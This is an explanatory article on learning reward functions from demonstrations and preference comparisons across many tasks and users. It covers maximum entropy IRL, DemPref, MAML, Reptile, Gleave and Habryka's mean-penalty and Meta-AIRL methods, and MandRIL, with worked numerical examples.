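# Learning shared reward representations from many tasks and users: meta-learning and multi-task methods for demonstrations and preference queries

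## Learning a reward from demonstrations or comparisons, and why to pool tasks

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from their behaviour or judgements, instead of being given the goal by a programmer. The system learns a reward function, which scores states, actions, behaviours or responses by how well they serve what the person wants. A robot can then plan the movement with the highest score, and a developer can train a language model toward responses that score well.

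*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu et al., 2023) describes a home robot that brings a mug of coffee to the table. On some days its owner wants the mug carried low, so that a favourite mug would survive a slip. On others, steam from a meal confuses the robot's sensors, and the owner wants plenty of clearance. A full mug should stay away from the laptop, while a single espresso may pass close to it to leave the rest of the table free. A second person in the household might not mind about the laptop but dislike a tilted mug. The right reward changes with the person and the day, but it depends on the same few quantities: height above the table, distance from the laptop and angle of the mug. A robot that already represented these quantities would need only a few examples to learn how a new person weighs them.

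Meta-learning and multi-task methods try to extract such common quantities from many tasks at once. A task here is one reward the system has to learn, whether for a job, a goal or an individual user. An owner whose preferences about laptops differ between two moods therefore counts as two tasks.

### What demonstrations and comparisons reveal

A demonstration is a recorded example of the desired behaviour, which the learner assumes is close to optimal for an unknown reward. Inferring a reward function from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In a preference query, a person judges which of two behaviours or responses is better. To learn from either, the system needs a likelihood, a formula for how probable the data would be if a candidate reward were the true one.

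For demonstrations, many of the methods start from a model that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed. Write τ for a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) and R(τ) for its return, the reward summed along it. Then

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. Two trajectories with the same return are equally likely, and each extra unit of return multiplies the probability by about 2.7. The name comes from the derivation. Many distributions over trajectories reproduce the average features of the demonstrations, and this one has the highest entropy among them, so it adds no preference that the data don't call for. The formula is exact when actions have certain outcomes. For chancy environments Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation, which assumes that the randomness has little effect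 on behaviour.

Learning means choosing the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the average features of the demonstrations minus the average features predicted under the current reward. When people keep the mug farther from the laptop than the model predicts, the weight on laptop distance goes up. The prediction step takes the most computation, because every change to the reward means solving the planning problem again.

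For comparisons the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The maximum entropy formula reduces to this one when there are only two trajectories to choose from, and Z, which is usually hard to compute, then has just two terms. Fitting the reward becomes ordinary classification, with the person's answers as labels. A and B can be whole trajectories, short segments of them, or two replies from a language model.

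In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) argue for collecting demonstrations first and then preference queries. Their method, DemPref, takes the features as given and learns only their weights. It uses a few demonstrations to form a rough belief about the weights, then refines that belief with successive queries. A demonstration carries information about every feature at once, but it is noisy. People are bad at steering robot arms, and what they do doesn't always match what they want. Bıyık and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do themselves. The answer to a query is less noisy but carries much less information. A choice between two options yields at most one bit, so singling out one of a thousand equally likely rewards takes at least ten answers, even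 with perfect questions and no mistakes.

It is also hard to find questions that both narrow down the reward and are easy to answer. A car that is unsure whether its owner likes to merge at 20 or at 30 miles an hour could ask about 24.9 against 25.1, which would split the range in half, but no human can answer that question. DemPref can pick the query with the highest information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty in giving it. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, for queries chosen this way, collecting demonstrations first is at least as informative as asking the queries first. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, whereas a robot can choose better questions once it has a rough idea of the reward.

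In their simulations, one demonstration plus 10 queries did as well as 30 queries alone on a driving task, 35 on a lunar lander and 20 on a robot arm. More demonstrations were not reliably better. On the arm, where good ones are hard to produce, starting from three slowed the learning compared with starting from one. Fifteen people then trained a physical arm in two ways, with five demonstrations or with one demonstration and 15 queries. They preferred the mixed system and thought its robot did the job better, but they did not rate it easier to use, and several complained about the 45 seconds or so that the robot took to come up with each query. (These tests used an older rule for choosing queries. In separate trials information gain learned faster, and people found its questions easier.)

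Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) later explained part of this pattern in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They assume an error-free teacher and a reward that is linear in known features. Each comparison then rules out the possible weights on one side of a plane. A demonstration gives many such constraints, because it has to be at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point. With five pieces of feedback in a small gridworld, demonstrations left the smallest set of candidate rewards. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed the set more than demonstrations did, because they can also rank two bad trajectories, or two that start in different places, which demonstrations never do. Real teachers make errors, so it is unknown how much feedback this reversal takes in practice, but the low-data result is consistent with what Bıyık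 and colleagues saw. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, also found that combining types of feedback often helps, using an algorithm that accepts examples of what not to do as well.

### Why one task's data leave the reward open

DemPref needs only 10 or 15 answers because an engineer has already supplied the right features. Even with those features, a robot can learn the wrong weights from the data. In the user study, the robots that learned from five demonstrations often put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle. The mistake did not show in the training layout, but in a test layout with the obstacle closer to the robot, some did not even try to reach the goal.

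Ziebart and colleagues call the recovery of exact weights an ill-posed problem, because many rewards make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every behaviour optimal. The maximum entropy likelihood counts against the zero reward, which would make all trajectories equally likely and purposeful demonstrations therefore improbable. But a likelihood can only separate rewards that predict different behaviour in the situations observed. Suppose a robot watches someone carry coffee through a kitchen where the laptop is always on the left and the person always passes on the right. "Keep away from the laptop" and "keep to the right" fit equally well until somebody moves the laptop. More data from the same kitchen may not help, and Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous.

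The problem gets worse when nobody supplies the features. A hand-written list of features keeps the number of unknowns small, but no engineer can foresee everything a user will care about. A neural network that reads raw positions or pixels needs no list, but it must learn from the same handful of examples both which features matter and how they trade off. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019) see little reason to expect a reward fitted this way to generalise.

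A flexible network will also use any feature that happens to correlate with the person's choices. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a reward for a feeding robot that got 97.6% of unseen comparisons right. However, the reward had learned to use the signed gap between spoon and mouth instead of the distance, so the robot that optimised it moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The reward was trained on more than 50,000 comparisons, so a large dataset does not by itself prevent this error.

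The number of comparisons needed is also a problem. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, note that PEBBLE, an earlier method that learns each task from scratch, needed 25,000 comparisons to teach a robot to open a drawer. At ten seconds per answer, that would take a person about 70 hours. Experimenters avoid this by having a program answer the queries, but that doesn't help a person with a new robot.

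### The shared part and the task's own part

Data from other tasks are the natural supplement. The crudest way to use them is to assume that everyone wants the same thing. Ziebart and colleagues did roughly this when they fitted a single set of weights, over 22 counts of road types and turns, to GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. This is reasonable for people who share a trade and a road network, but it fails in the coffee household. If one person wants the mug near the laptop and another wants it far away just as strongly, the single reward that best fits their pooled answers gives the laptop no weight, which is wrong for both.

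The alternative is to split the reward in two. For task i, write

R_i(τ) = g_i(φ(τ)).

Here φ is the reward representation, the learned features that all tasks share and from which rewards are computed. Each task i has its own function g_i, which in the simplest case is a weighted sum of these features. The two people above put opposite weights on laptop distance, but both provide evidence that it belongs in φ.

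All the methods assume that φ is common to the tasks, including unseen ones, and that g_i can be fitted from little data. Sharing φ can greatly reduce the data needed for a new task. In a simulated robot arm environment that Bobu and colleagues built for *SIRL*, a trajectory consists of 21 states with 97 numbers each, or 2,037 inputs, while the simulated person's reward depends on four features. Once φ is learned, only four weights have to be estimated from a new user's data.

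Pooling can also break coincidences. If the laptop sits on the left in one kitchen and by the window in the next, "keep to the right" stops explaining people's choices. This works only to the extent that the pool varies. If every kitchen has the laptop on the left, adding more users doesn't help rule out that explanation. The learned representation can also leave out features that matter. If no training user cares about a feature, nothing in the training data favors including it in φ, and no choice of weights can then express the preference of a new user who does care about it. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, a survey of robot learning by Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), gives a criterion that addresses both problems. A good representation lets a simple linear map recover the person's own features, and it has as few dimensions as possible, because spare dimensions can encode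 coincidences.

Meta-learning and multi-task methods learn φ and g_i from the same data, which people provided to teach the full reward. A person who answers "which of these is better?" never states which features matter, so the system has to infer the features from the answers. These methods are practical because they need only ordinary demonstrations and preference labels. In *SIRL*, Bobu and colleagues object that this amounts to hoping a good representation emerges as a by-product, and they prefer to ask people directly which behaviours are similar.

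Not every method explicitly separates φ from g_i. Shared structure is the broader term for whatever a method learns across tasks and reuses. It may be an average reward, a starting point for training, a set of features, or a network that infers the task from data.

### Multi-task pretraining and MAML

All of this assumes a task distribution, the population from which both the training tasks and new tasks are drawn. Much depends on this assumption, and Bobu and colleagues write in their survey that designers "trade hand-crafting features for hand-crafting task distributions". Adaptation means fitting a new task's reward from a few examples, starting from the shared structure. The new task is typically to learn the reward of an unseen user, someone absent from training who supplies a few demonstrations or answers.

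Multi-task pretraining is the simpler way to get a shared structure. It trains one model on all the training tasks together, without optimising for later fine-tuning, and then fine-tunes it on the new task. For rewards, the usual design shares the first layers across all training users and gives each user a separate output. A new user gets a new output on top of the shared layers. Each user has a separate output because a model with only one would average the two laptop preferences.

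*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, which optimises for the fine-tuning step. It looks for a full set of initial network weights θ from which a few gradient steps on a new task work well. MAML splits each training task's data into one set for adaptation and one held-out set. Let L_i be the loss on task i, which is the negative log-likelihood under the maximum entropy model for demonstrations or the Bradley–Terry model for comparisons. Training repeats two updates.

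1. The inner update adapts the starting point to each sampled task, using that task's adaptation data:
 θ_i′ = θ − α ∇L_i(θ; adaptation data)
2. The outer update moves the starting point itself, so that the adapted weights do better on the held-out data:
 θ ← θ − β ∇_θ Σ_i L_i(θ_i′; held-out data)

The numbers α and β are step sizes. When a new user arrives, only the inner update runs, for one or more steps. The data are split into two sets so that the outer loss measures whether the adapted reward generalises to held-out examples. If the outer loss reused the adaptation examples, a starting point that only memorises a handful of examples quickly would also achieve a low loss.

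Joint training and MAML can choose different starting points. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and two tasks, with losses ½θ² and ½·9(θ − 10)². Joint training minimises the sum of the losses, which gives θ = 9, close to the second task's optimum because that loss is steeper. One gradient step with α = 0.1 covers 90% of the distance to the optimum on the steep task but only 10% on the shallow one. MAML minimises the sum of the losses after this step, so it starts at θ = 1, near the optimum of the task that adapts slowly. After the step, the two losses add up to about 4, compared with 33 from the joint starting point. If both tasks were equally steep, the two methods would choose the same point.

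The outer update differentiates through the inner one, which requires second derivatives. Finn and colleagues found that dropping them made the network computation about a third faster and barely reduced accuracy, from 48.7% to 48.1% on a test of recognising new image classes from one example each. Maximum entropy IRL requires more computation, since the inner and outer gradients each require solving a planning problem.

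Their best-known illustration uses sine waves. Each task is a wave with its own height and phase, and the learner must fit a new wave from a few points. A network pretrained on all the waves and then fine-tuned on five points overfitted badly, while the MAML network recovered the wave, even across the half of the range where it had seen no points. This comparison favors MAML, however, because the pretrained network had one output and no input identifying the wave, so it could learn little more than an average of contradictory curves. In simulated locomotion, pretraining on other tasks sometimes did worse than starting from random weights, an effect called negative transfer.

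The gap between pretraining and meta-learning was smaller in fairer comparisons. Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, used the same architecture and optimiser for both methods on 21 few-shot benchmarks. On average, pretraining did better when the tasks in a benchmark were similar and MAML did better when they were diverse, but the average difference was below 0.2 standard deviations, which statisticians consider small. Wang, Zhao and Li (2021), in *Bridging Multi-Task Learning and Meta-Learning*, proved that sufficiently deep and over-parameterised networks make similar predictions on the same unseen task whether they are trained with multi-task learning or gradient-based meta-learning, which is a theoretical reason to expect a small difference.

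Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on video games and robot manipulation and tested them on new levels, games and manipulation tasks. Multi-task pretraining with fine-tuning equalled or beat three meta-learning methods, and it was simpler and needed less computation. They argue that meta-learning's earlier successes came on variations of a single task, such as running forward or backward.

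These experiments trained policies, not rewards, in settings where a single observation always reveals which task the agent faces. That condition holds reasonably well for a robot that moves from opening drawers to pushing buttons, but not for two people in the same kitchen with the same mug who differ only in what they want. In that case the system can tell the tasks apart only from the demonstrations or answers, so the case for plain pretraining is stronger for new jobs than for new users.

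## Pulling each task's reward toward the average: Gleave and Habryka's gridworld

The simplest structure tasks can share is an average. If most people's reward weights lie near a common mean, a new person's weights probably do too, and the algorithm only has to learn from a few demonstrations how that person differs from the mean. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built this idea into an existing IRL algorithm by adding one term to its loss. Earlier researchers had either modelled the whole distribution of rewards across tasks or sorted demonstrations into groups and fitted one reward per group.

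### A common prior, or one reward per cluster

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, treat each task's reward as a draw from one unknown distribution. They place a second distribution, the hyperprior, over the possible forms of the first, and update both on the demonstrations from every task. A robot that had watched twenty households would learn how much people care about the laptop on average and how widely they differ.

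Gleave and Habryka's simplest algorithm draws a candidate distribution from the hyperprior, then a reward for each task from that distribution. It solves the planning problem for each reward and weights the whole set by the joint probability of all the demonstrations under those rewards. In a test on 20 tasks in small random environments, with one 50-step demonstration each, the multi-task model (with a somewhat better sampler) produced better policies than a model with one common reward. Its advantage grew with the number of tasks. But a set of rewards gets a high weight only if it fits every task, so with many tasks almost all the computation is wasted. Gleave and Habryka call the inference intractable even for moderately sized environments with finitely many states.

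Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, start from demonstrations that aren't labeled by goal. Their algorithm alternates between two steps. It uses the current rewards to compute the probability that each demonstration came from each cluster, then refits each cluster's reward by ordinary IRL, weighting each demonstration by that probability. They tested it on a small grid with puddles, using 12 demonstrations from two experts, one who walked around the puddles and one who ignored them. They allowed five clusters, and the algorithm found two distinct policies, with the other three clusters duplicating them.

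When a new demonstration arrives, the system calculates how likely each cluster is to have produced it, then acts on an average of the clusters' rewards weighted by those probabilities. In a driving simulator with four driving styles, this worked better than learning from the new driver alone or from all the drivers' data pooled together.

The user has to choose the number of clusters in advance. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, removed that requirement with a Dirichlet process, a prior under which a demonstration joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to the cluster's size and otherwise starts a new one. They collected three playthroughs of a Mario game from each of four players with different styles. The method found five clusters and put only one playthrough with the wrong player. In their driving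 experiment, the earlier algorithm got stuck in poor solutions even with the correct number of clusters. It lost an average of 4.53 in value, compared with 0.52 for fitting every demonstration separately and 0.35 for the Dirichlet process version.

These methods pool data within a cluster, but they share nothing between clusters. Once each demonstration has its cluster, the probability of the rewards in Choi and Kim's model splits into a product:

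p(r_1, …, r_K | demonstrations, clusters) = Π_k p(r_k | demonstrations in cluster k).

Every factor uses the same prior, with a centre and spread fixed beforehand by the engineer, so demonstrations in one cluster carry no information about another cluster's reward. Suppose two members of the coffee household disagree about the laptop but both hate a tilted mug. A clustering method correctly separates them, but then has to learn about tilt twice, each time from half the data. A third person who resembles neither gets a new cluster, and the method learns their reward without using the first two people's data.

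Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, acknowledge that their method has this property. They combined the Dirichlet process with maximum entropy IRL and tested it on a simulated robot arm that sorts onions in two ways, either inspecting each one closely or rolling several over for a quick look. The learned behaviours came closer to the expert's accuracy than those of the two earlier clustering methods. However, when inspecting closely, the robot sometimes picked up and put down the same onion repeatedly, because the algorithm had learned a bad weight for one feature. The method had no way to use the other technique's demonstrations, and it is unknown whether they could have corrected that weight.

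Recent work has improved the clustering more than the sharing. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, sorted demonstrations of two reward types on a 10 by 10 grid without error. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, group demonstrations by how similar the movements look. This works in continuous environments, although most methods of this kind do not, according to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026). Mone and colleagues still run a separate IRL algorithm on each cluster.

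### A penalty on the distance from the mean

Gleave and Habryka assume that each demonstration is labelled with its task, and they study how demonstrations of one task can help in learning the rewards of others. They start from maximum causal entropy IRL, a later version of Ziebart and colleagues' model that handles stochastic environments properly by letting an action depend on what has happened so far, but not on how later chance events will turn out. The reward of task i is a weighted sum of features, with weights θ_i.

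Now assume that each θ_i comes from a normal distribution around a common mean θ̄, with variance σ² in every direction. By Bayes' rule, the most probable weights maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations times this prior. Taking the negative logarithm and dropping constants turns that into a loss to minimise:

L_i(θ_i) = −Σ_j log p(τ_ij | θ_i) + (λ/2) ‖θ_i − θ̄‖², with λ = 1/σ².

Here τ_ij is the jth demonstration of task i. The first term is the ordinary IRL loss. The second is a penalty on the squared distance between the task's weights and the mean, and it is stronger when the tasks vary less. To reduce the loss, the algorithm moves θ_i in the direction

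Σ_j [F(τ_ij) − F(π_i)] − λ(θ_i − θ̄),

where F(τ_ij) is the feature total of the demonstration and F(π_i) is the total that the current reward predicts. This is the usual feature-matching gradient plus a pull toward the mean. Nobody knows θ̄ in advance, so the algorithm takes the average of all the tasks' current weights and updates it as they change. The extra computation is negligible.

(The loss printed in the paper has a sign error. It adds the penalty to the log-likelihood itself, so minimising it would make the demonstrations improbable, and maximising it would drive the tasks apart. The printed gradient has the right signs.)

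An example with a single weight shows what the penalty does. Suppose each demonstration directly measures the weight with noise of variance 1. The group mean is 1, the new task's measurements average 3, and λ is 4. After n measurements the estimate is

θ = (3n + 4·1) / (n + 4).

The estimate is 1.4 after one measurement and 2.67 after twenty. The penalty has the same effect as four extra measurements equal to the group mean, so it outweighs the data at first and matters less as more measurements are added.

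After one measurement, the estimate is good for most people but bad for unusual ones. Setting λ = 4 amounts to assuming that people's weights have a standard deviation of 0.5 around the mean. For someone whose true weight is 1.5, the penalty cuts the expected squared error after one measurement from 1 to 0.2. For someone whose true weight is 3, it raises the error from 1 to 2.6, which is negative transfer. Such a person is four standard deviations from the mean and should be very rare if the prior is right, but a real population may have more of these people than a normal distribution predicts.

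Statisticians call this compromise between separate models and one shared model partial pooling. *Active learning for regression in engineering populations* (2024) applies it to groups of similar engineering structures. Setting λ to zero fits each task separately, while as λ grows without limit, all tasks get the same reward, whatever their demonstrations. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) makes the same point about a normal prior in single-task IRL, where the expert's data stop having any effect as the prior variance goes to zero.

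The penalty has less effect as demonstrations accumulate in this example because the loss sums over them, but Gleave and Habryka's published gradient averages over them. With an average, the estimate would stay at 1.4 after twenty measurements or two thousand, unless the user lowered λ as the data came in. Anyone reimplementing the method has to choose between the sum and the average, and a good λ for one will be wrong for the other.

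In real IRL, demonstrations provide only indirect evidence about the weights, and they are informative about some weights but not others. If everyone in a kitchen keeps the mug level, their demonstrations can show that tilting is bad but may give no information about a hot stove on the far side of the room. A weight that hardly affects the likelihood of the new person's demonstrations stays near the mean, so its estimate comes mostly from other people's data.

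The penalty does not learn a reward representation, since the features are fixed and the tasks share only an average. It also applies the same strength to every weight. People may agree almost perfectly about spilled coffee and differ widely about the laptop, in which case the best penalty would be strong on the coffee weight and weak on the laptop weight. A single λ cannot express such differences in spread, though Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's approach can in principle learn them.

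### One or two demonstrations on a 9 by 9 grid

Gleave and Habryka tested the penalty on a 9 by 9 grid with walls and five kinds of square: dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. Dirt, grass and lava each have the same value in all three reward functions. Reward A is positive for silver and neutral for gold, reward B is positive for gold and neutral for silver, and reward A+B is positive for both.

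The researchers treated one reward at a time as the new task, with between 1 and 100 demonstrations, while the other two rewards had 1,000 each. A planner generated all the demonstrations from the true rewards. To make the problem harder, the researchers gave the algorithm no information about which squares were of the same kind, so it had to learn a separate reward for each square.

With the penalty, the algorithm recovered a reward that led to near-optimal behaviour in all five runs after two demonstrations, and in the best run after one. Single-task IRL needed at least 50 demonstrations even in its best run, and after 100 several runs still ended with a negative total reward. Joint training, a third method, fitted one reward to all the demonstrations together. It did well on A+B, because an agent that goes for either gold or silver does nearly as well as possible there. On A and B, even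 its best run never achieved a positive total reward. Joint training is a weak baseline, because the new task supplied at most 100 of about 2,100 demonstrations and the method had no way to give them extra weight.

With no demonstrations of the new task, every method failed on A and B, so the penalty did not succeed just because the average was already a good answer. The formula suggests why the average fails. Without data, the penalty sets A's reward to the average of the rewards for B and A+B. Gold is valuable under both of those but worthless under A, and silver is valuable under only one of them. One or two demonstrations of going to the silver are enough to correct this, while the average still supplies what the three tasks have in common, such as the location of the lava.

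The strength of the penalty mattered most when data were scarcest. Gleave and Habryka tried λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1. With few demonstrations, the weakest penalty gave erratic results across runs. The strongest did too, perhaps because it made the new task's reward too sensitive to which demonstrations the other tasks had. The middle value had the highest average and the least variation, and they used it in the comparison with the other methods. By 20 demonstrations, all three settings were near-optimal. However, a user with two demonstrations of a new task can't try several values of λ and keep the best. They would have to tune it beforehand by treating some of the training tasks as new, and assume that the next task is about as far from the mean as those were.

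The set-up also contributed to the size of the improvement. If the algorithm had been given each square's type, single-task IRL would have had only five values to learn instead of one for every open square, and would presumably have needed far fewer demonstrations. The learned average records that a particular square is bad, not that lava is bad, so it would be of no use on a grid with a different layout. The simulated demonstrators also behaved exactly as the algorithm assumes, which people do not. The experiment is good evidence that an average can replace dozens of demonstrations when tasks share an environment and differ in a few respects, but it doesn't test transfer to a new environment.

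Instead of a mean, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use k patterns shared by all agents. They assume that each agent's tendencies to choose one action over another are a weighted mixture of these patterns. Two people with opposite preferences about the laptop, who would cancel out in a mean, both provide data about the same pattern. An agent need not visit every state, as long as the agents who do visit a state differ enough to reveal all k patterns there. The slow step of turning behaviour into rewards then runs once per pattern instead of once per agent, which made the method up to 13 times faster than fitting each agent separately when there were 128 agents. It also recovered rewards better than the methods it was compared with in states that an agent had never visited. Like the penalty, it learns from agents in a single environment,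 but the rewards it learned also led to better decisions than the alternatives when the dynamics were changed.

### Meta-AIRL and the mountain car

Maximum causal entropy IRL needs a model of how the environment responds to actions, and the linear version needs features as well. Robots often have neither. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had introduced a method, AIRL, that needs only a simulator. It trains two networks against each other. A policy network acts in the simulator, and a discriminator tries to tell its actions from the expert's. The discriminator's estimate that action a in state s came from the expert is

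D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)),

where π(a | s) is the known probability that the policy takes that action, and f is the part that the discriminator learns. The policy then trains to look more like the expert, the discriminator trains again on the new behaviour, and so on. Because the formula already accounts for the policy's own probabilities, f can serve as a reward once training ends. Fu and colleagues reported good results on simulated robots with continuous movements, learning one task at a time.

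Gleave and Habryka advise against the obvious extension, penalising the distance between the tasks' network parameters, because a small change in some parameters can alter the reward a great deal while a large change in others does nothing. Suppose a tiny network computes the reward as a·b·x. The settings a = 10, b = 0.1 and a = 0.1, b = 10 both give a reward of x but are far apart, so the penalty would be large. Their average, a = b = 5.05, gives a reward of about 25.5x, which is wrong for both tasks. Changing b from 0.1 to 0.2 in the first setting moves the parameters only slightly but doubles the reward.

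Gleave and Habryka instead tried to learn a good starting point for the reward network. (At about the same time, Xu and colleagues applied MAML directly to maximum entropy IRL in their method MandRIL, which still needs finitely many states and known dynamics.) They chose Reptile, a cheaper relative of MAML from Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*. The combination, Meta-AIRL, repeats three steps:

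1. Pick a training task and copy the current starting point φ into a reward network.
2. Run several steps of AIRL on that task's demonstrations, which gives new parameters φ′.
3. Move the starting point part of the way toward the result: φ ← φ + ε(φ′ − φ).

Reptile needs no second derivatives and does not split each task's data into an adaptation set and a held-out set. With a single inner step, it is the same as joint training. Nichol and colleagues show that with more steps, the update also favours starting points where a step that helps on some of a task's examples helps on its other examples too.

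Reptile differs from MAML in the earlier example with losses ½θ² and ½·9(θ − 10)², where MAML started at 1 and joint training at 9. With steps of size 0.1, Reptile settles at 9 if it takes one inner step (the same as joint training), at about 7.1 if it takes five, and at 5 if it takes very many. The last value is the average of the two tasks' optima, so in this simple case Reptile with long inner training reaches the same kind of mean that the gridworld method uses.

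Combining Reptile with AIRL raises a difficulty that ordinary meta-learning doesn't have, because AIRL's reward network is trained against a policy, and that policy needs a starting point each time a task comes up. One version of Meta-AIRL starts with a random policy every time, which should work only where random behaviour covers most of the environment. The other keeps a separate policy for each task, but that policy can become badly outdated while the algorithm trains on other tasks.

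Gleave and Habryka tested both versions on a variant of the mountain car problem, in which a weak car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. Their variant has a flag on each of two peaks. The car gains 100 points for reaching the goal flag and loses 100 for touching the decoy. In the fixed test, the goal was always on the left in one task and on the right in the other. Single-task AIRL and Meta-AIRL were both near-optimal. The single-task method needed only a few demonstrations, so meta-learning had little left to improve.

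In the variable test, the goal was the blue flag in one task and the red flag in the other, and the flags switched sides at random between episodes. Single-task AIRL could not reliably find a good solution even with 100 demonstrations, and Meta-AIRL failed too. Reptile learns from the result of inner training, which made no consistent progress here.

The best behaviour in this test has two modes, since the car must sometimes go left and sometimes right. Gleave and Habryka suspect something like mode collapse, a known failure of adversarial training in which a generator produces only one of several kinds of output it should produce. They think AIRL works well only when one kind of trajectory is always best, which is largely true of standard simulated robot benchmarks but not of practical jobs such as assembling something in several steps. They did not test this explanation directly.

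They also found that when they trained a new policy on a reward learned by AIRL, the policy failed from most random starting points, even where AIRL's own policy performed well. The reward network had overfitted to the policy it had trained against. This is a serious defect because AIRL is meant to produce a reward that a robot can reuse.

The mountain car results are therefore weak evidence about whether a shared starting point helps. One test was too easy to show a benefit, and in the other the underlying IRL method did not work. The final task in each test had also been among the training tasks, so neither test measured adaptation to an unseen task. PEMIRL, the multi-task IRL method from *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, later handled continuous control by inferring a latent context variable from a demonstration instead of learning a starting point.

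## Learning a starting point from demonstrations: MandRIL

Meta-AIRL's failure on the mountain car left open whether a learned starting point helps reward learning, because the underlying IRL method did not work there. Xu and colleagues tested the idea with maximum entropy IRL, which does work on small problems. Their method, MandRIL (Meta Reward and Intention Learning), appeared in 2018, the same year as Gleave and Habryka's paper, and was published in 2019. Because it does not handle continuous control or unknown dynamics, it can compute the IRL gradient by planning, without training a discriminator or a second network. The reward comes from a neural network that takes images as input, so what the tasks share can carry over to a new layout, which was not possible with the gridworld average.

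### Differentiating through an IRL step

In each round, the algorithm samples a batch of training tasks and splits each task's demonstrations into an adaptation set and a held-out set. For each task it then takes five steps:

1. It plans under the current reward to get the maximum entropy policy, and follows that policy forward in time to get the expected number of visits to each state.
2. It subtracts the average number of visits in the adaptation demonstrations. The difference is the gradient of the IRL loss with respect to each state's reward.
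3. It passes this gradient back through the network and takes a step. Rewards tend to fall where the policy goes more often than the demonstrator, and to rise where it goes less often.
4. It repeats the first two steps with the adapted reward and the held-out demonstrations.
5. It works out how a change in the starting weights would have changed the adapted reward, and moves the starting weights so that the held-out demonstrations become more probable.

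The fifth step differentiates through the third, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a robot can carry the coffee by a left or a right route, and both start with a reward of 0, so the expected number of visits to each is 0.5. If the demonstration goes right, the expected visits minus the demonstrated visits are +0.5 for the left route and −0.5 for the right. A step of size 1 subtracts these differences from the rewards, which become −0.5 and +0.5, and the probability of going right rises from 50% to 73%.

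Suppose the right route's reward had started slightly higher, at ε. The model would already have predicted more visits on the right and fewer on the left, so the step would have corrected both rewards by less. The gap between the adapted rewards would grow by only about ε/2. An algorithm that ignored this effect would overestimate the gain from moving the starting point.

In general, the derivative of the expected visits with respect to the rewards is the covariance matrix of the visits, as Xu and colleagues derive in an appendix. Raising the reward on one route draws visits away from the other, and the entries off the diagonal record this. (The formula in the main text of the paper keeps only the diagonal. In the two-route example, that would make the gap grow by 0.75ε, half as much again as the true value, so anyone reimplementing the method should use the full matrix.)

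Dynamic programming plans by sweeping through all the states once per time step, so there must be few enough states to list. It also needs the probability of each outcome of each action, which a robot in a real kitchen rarely has. The images can be large, because the planner works on the list of states, not the pixels. In the first of the two test environments, the network's input is an image of 80 by 80 pixels, but the planner handles only 400 squares, eight moves and at most 15 time steps.

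*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* notes another restriction, that the training demonstrations must be grouped by task. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, object that meta-learning for IRL typically needs access to every training task's environment as well as the demonstrations. A company might have recordings of robots cleaning many homes, but it can't easily recreate the homes.

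### Why the starting point is not an average

A milder version of the earlier two-task example shows what MAML optimises for. The reward has one parameter, θ, and the two tasks have losses 0.5θ² and 2(θ − 1)², so their optima are 0 and 1. With a step size of 0.2, one gradient step covers 20% of the distance to the optimum on the first task and 80% on the second.

| Starting point | θ | Total loss before adaptation | Total loss after one step |
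|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.208 |
| Average of the two optima | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.100 |
| MAML | 0.2 | 1.300 | 0.064 |

MAML's starting point is the worst of the three rewards before adaptation but the best after it. As in the earlier example, it is close to the optimum of the slow task.

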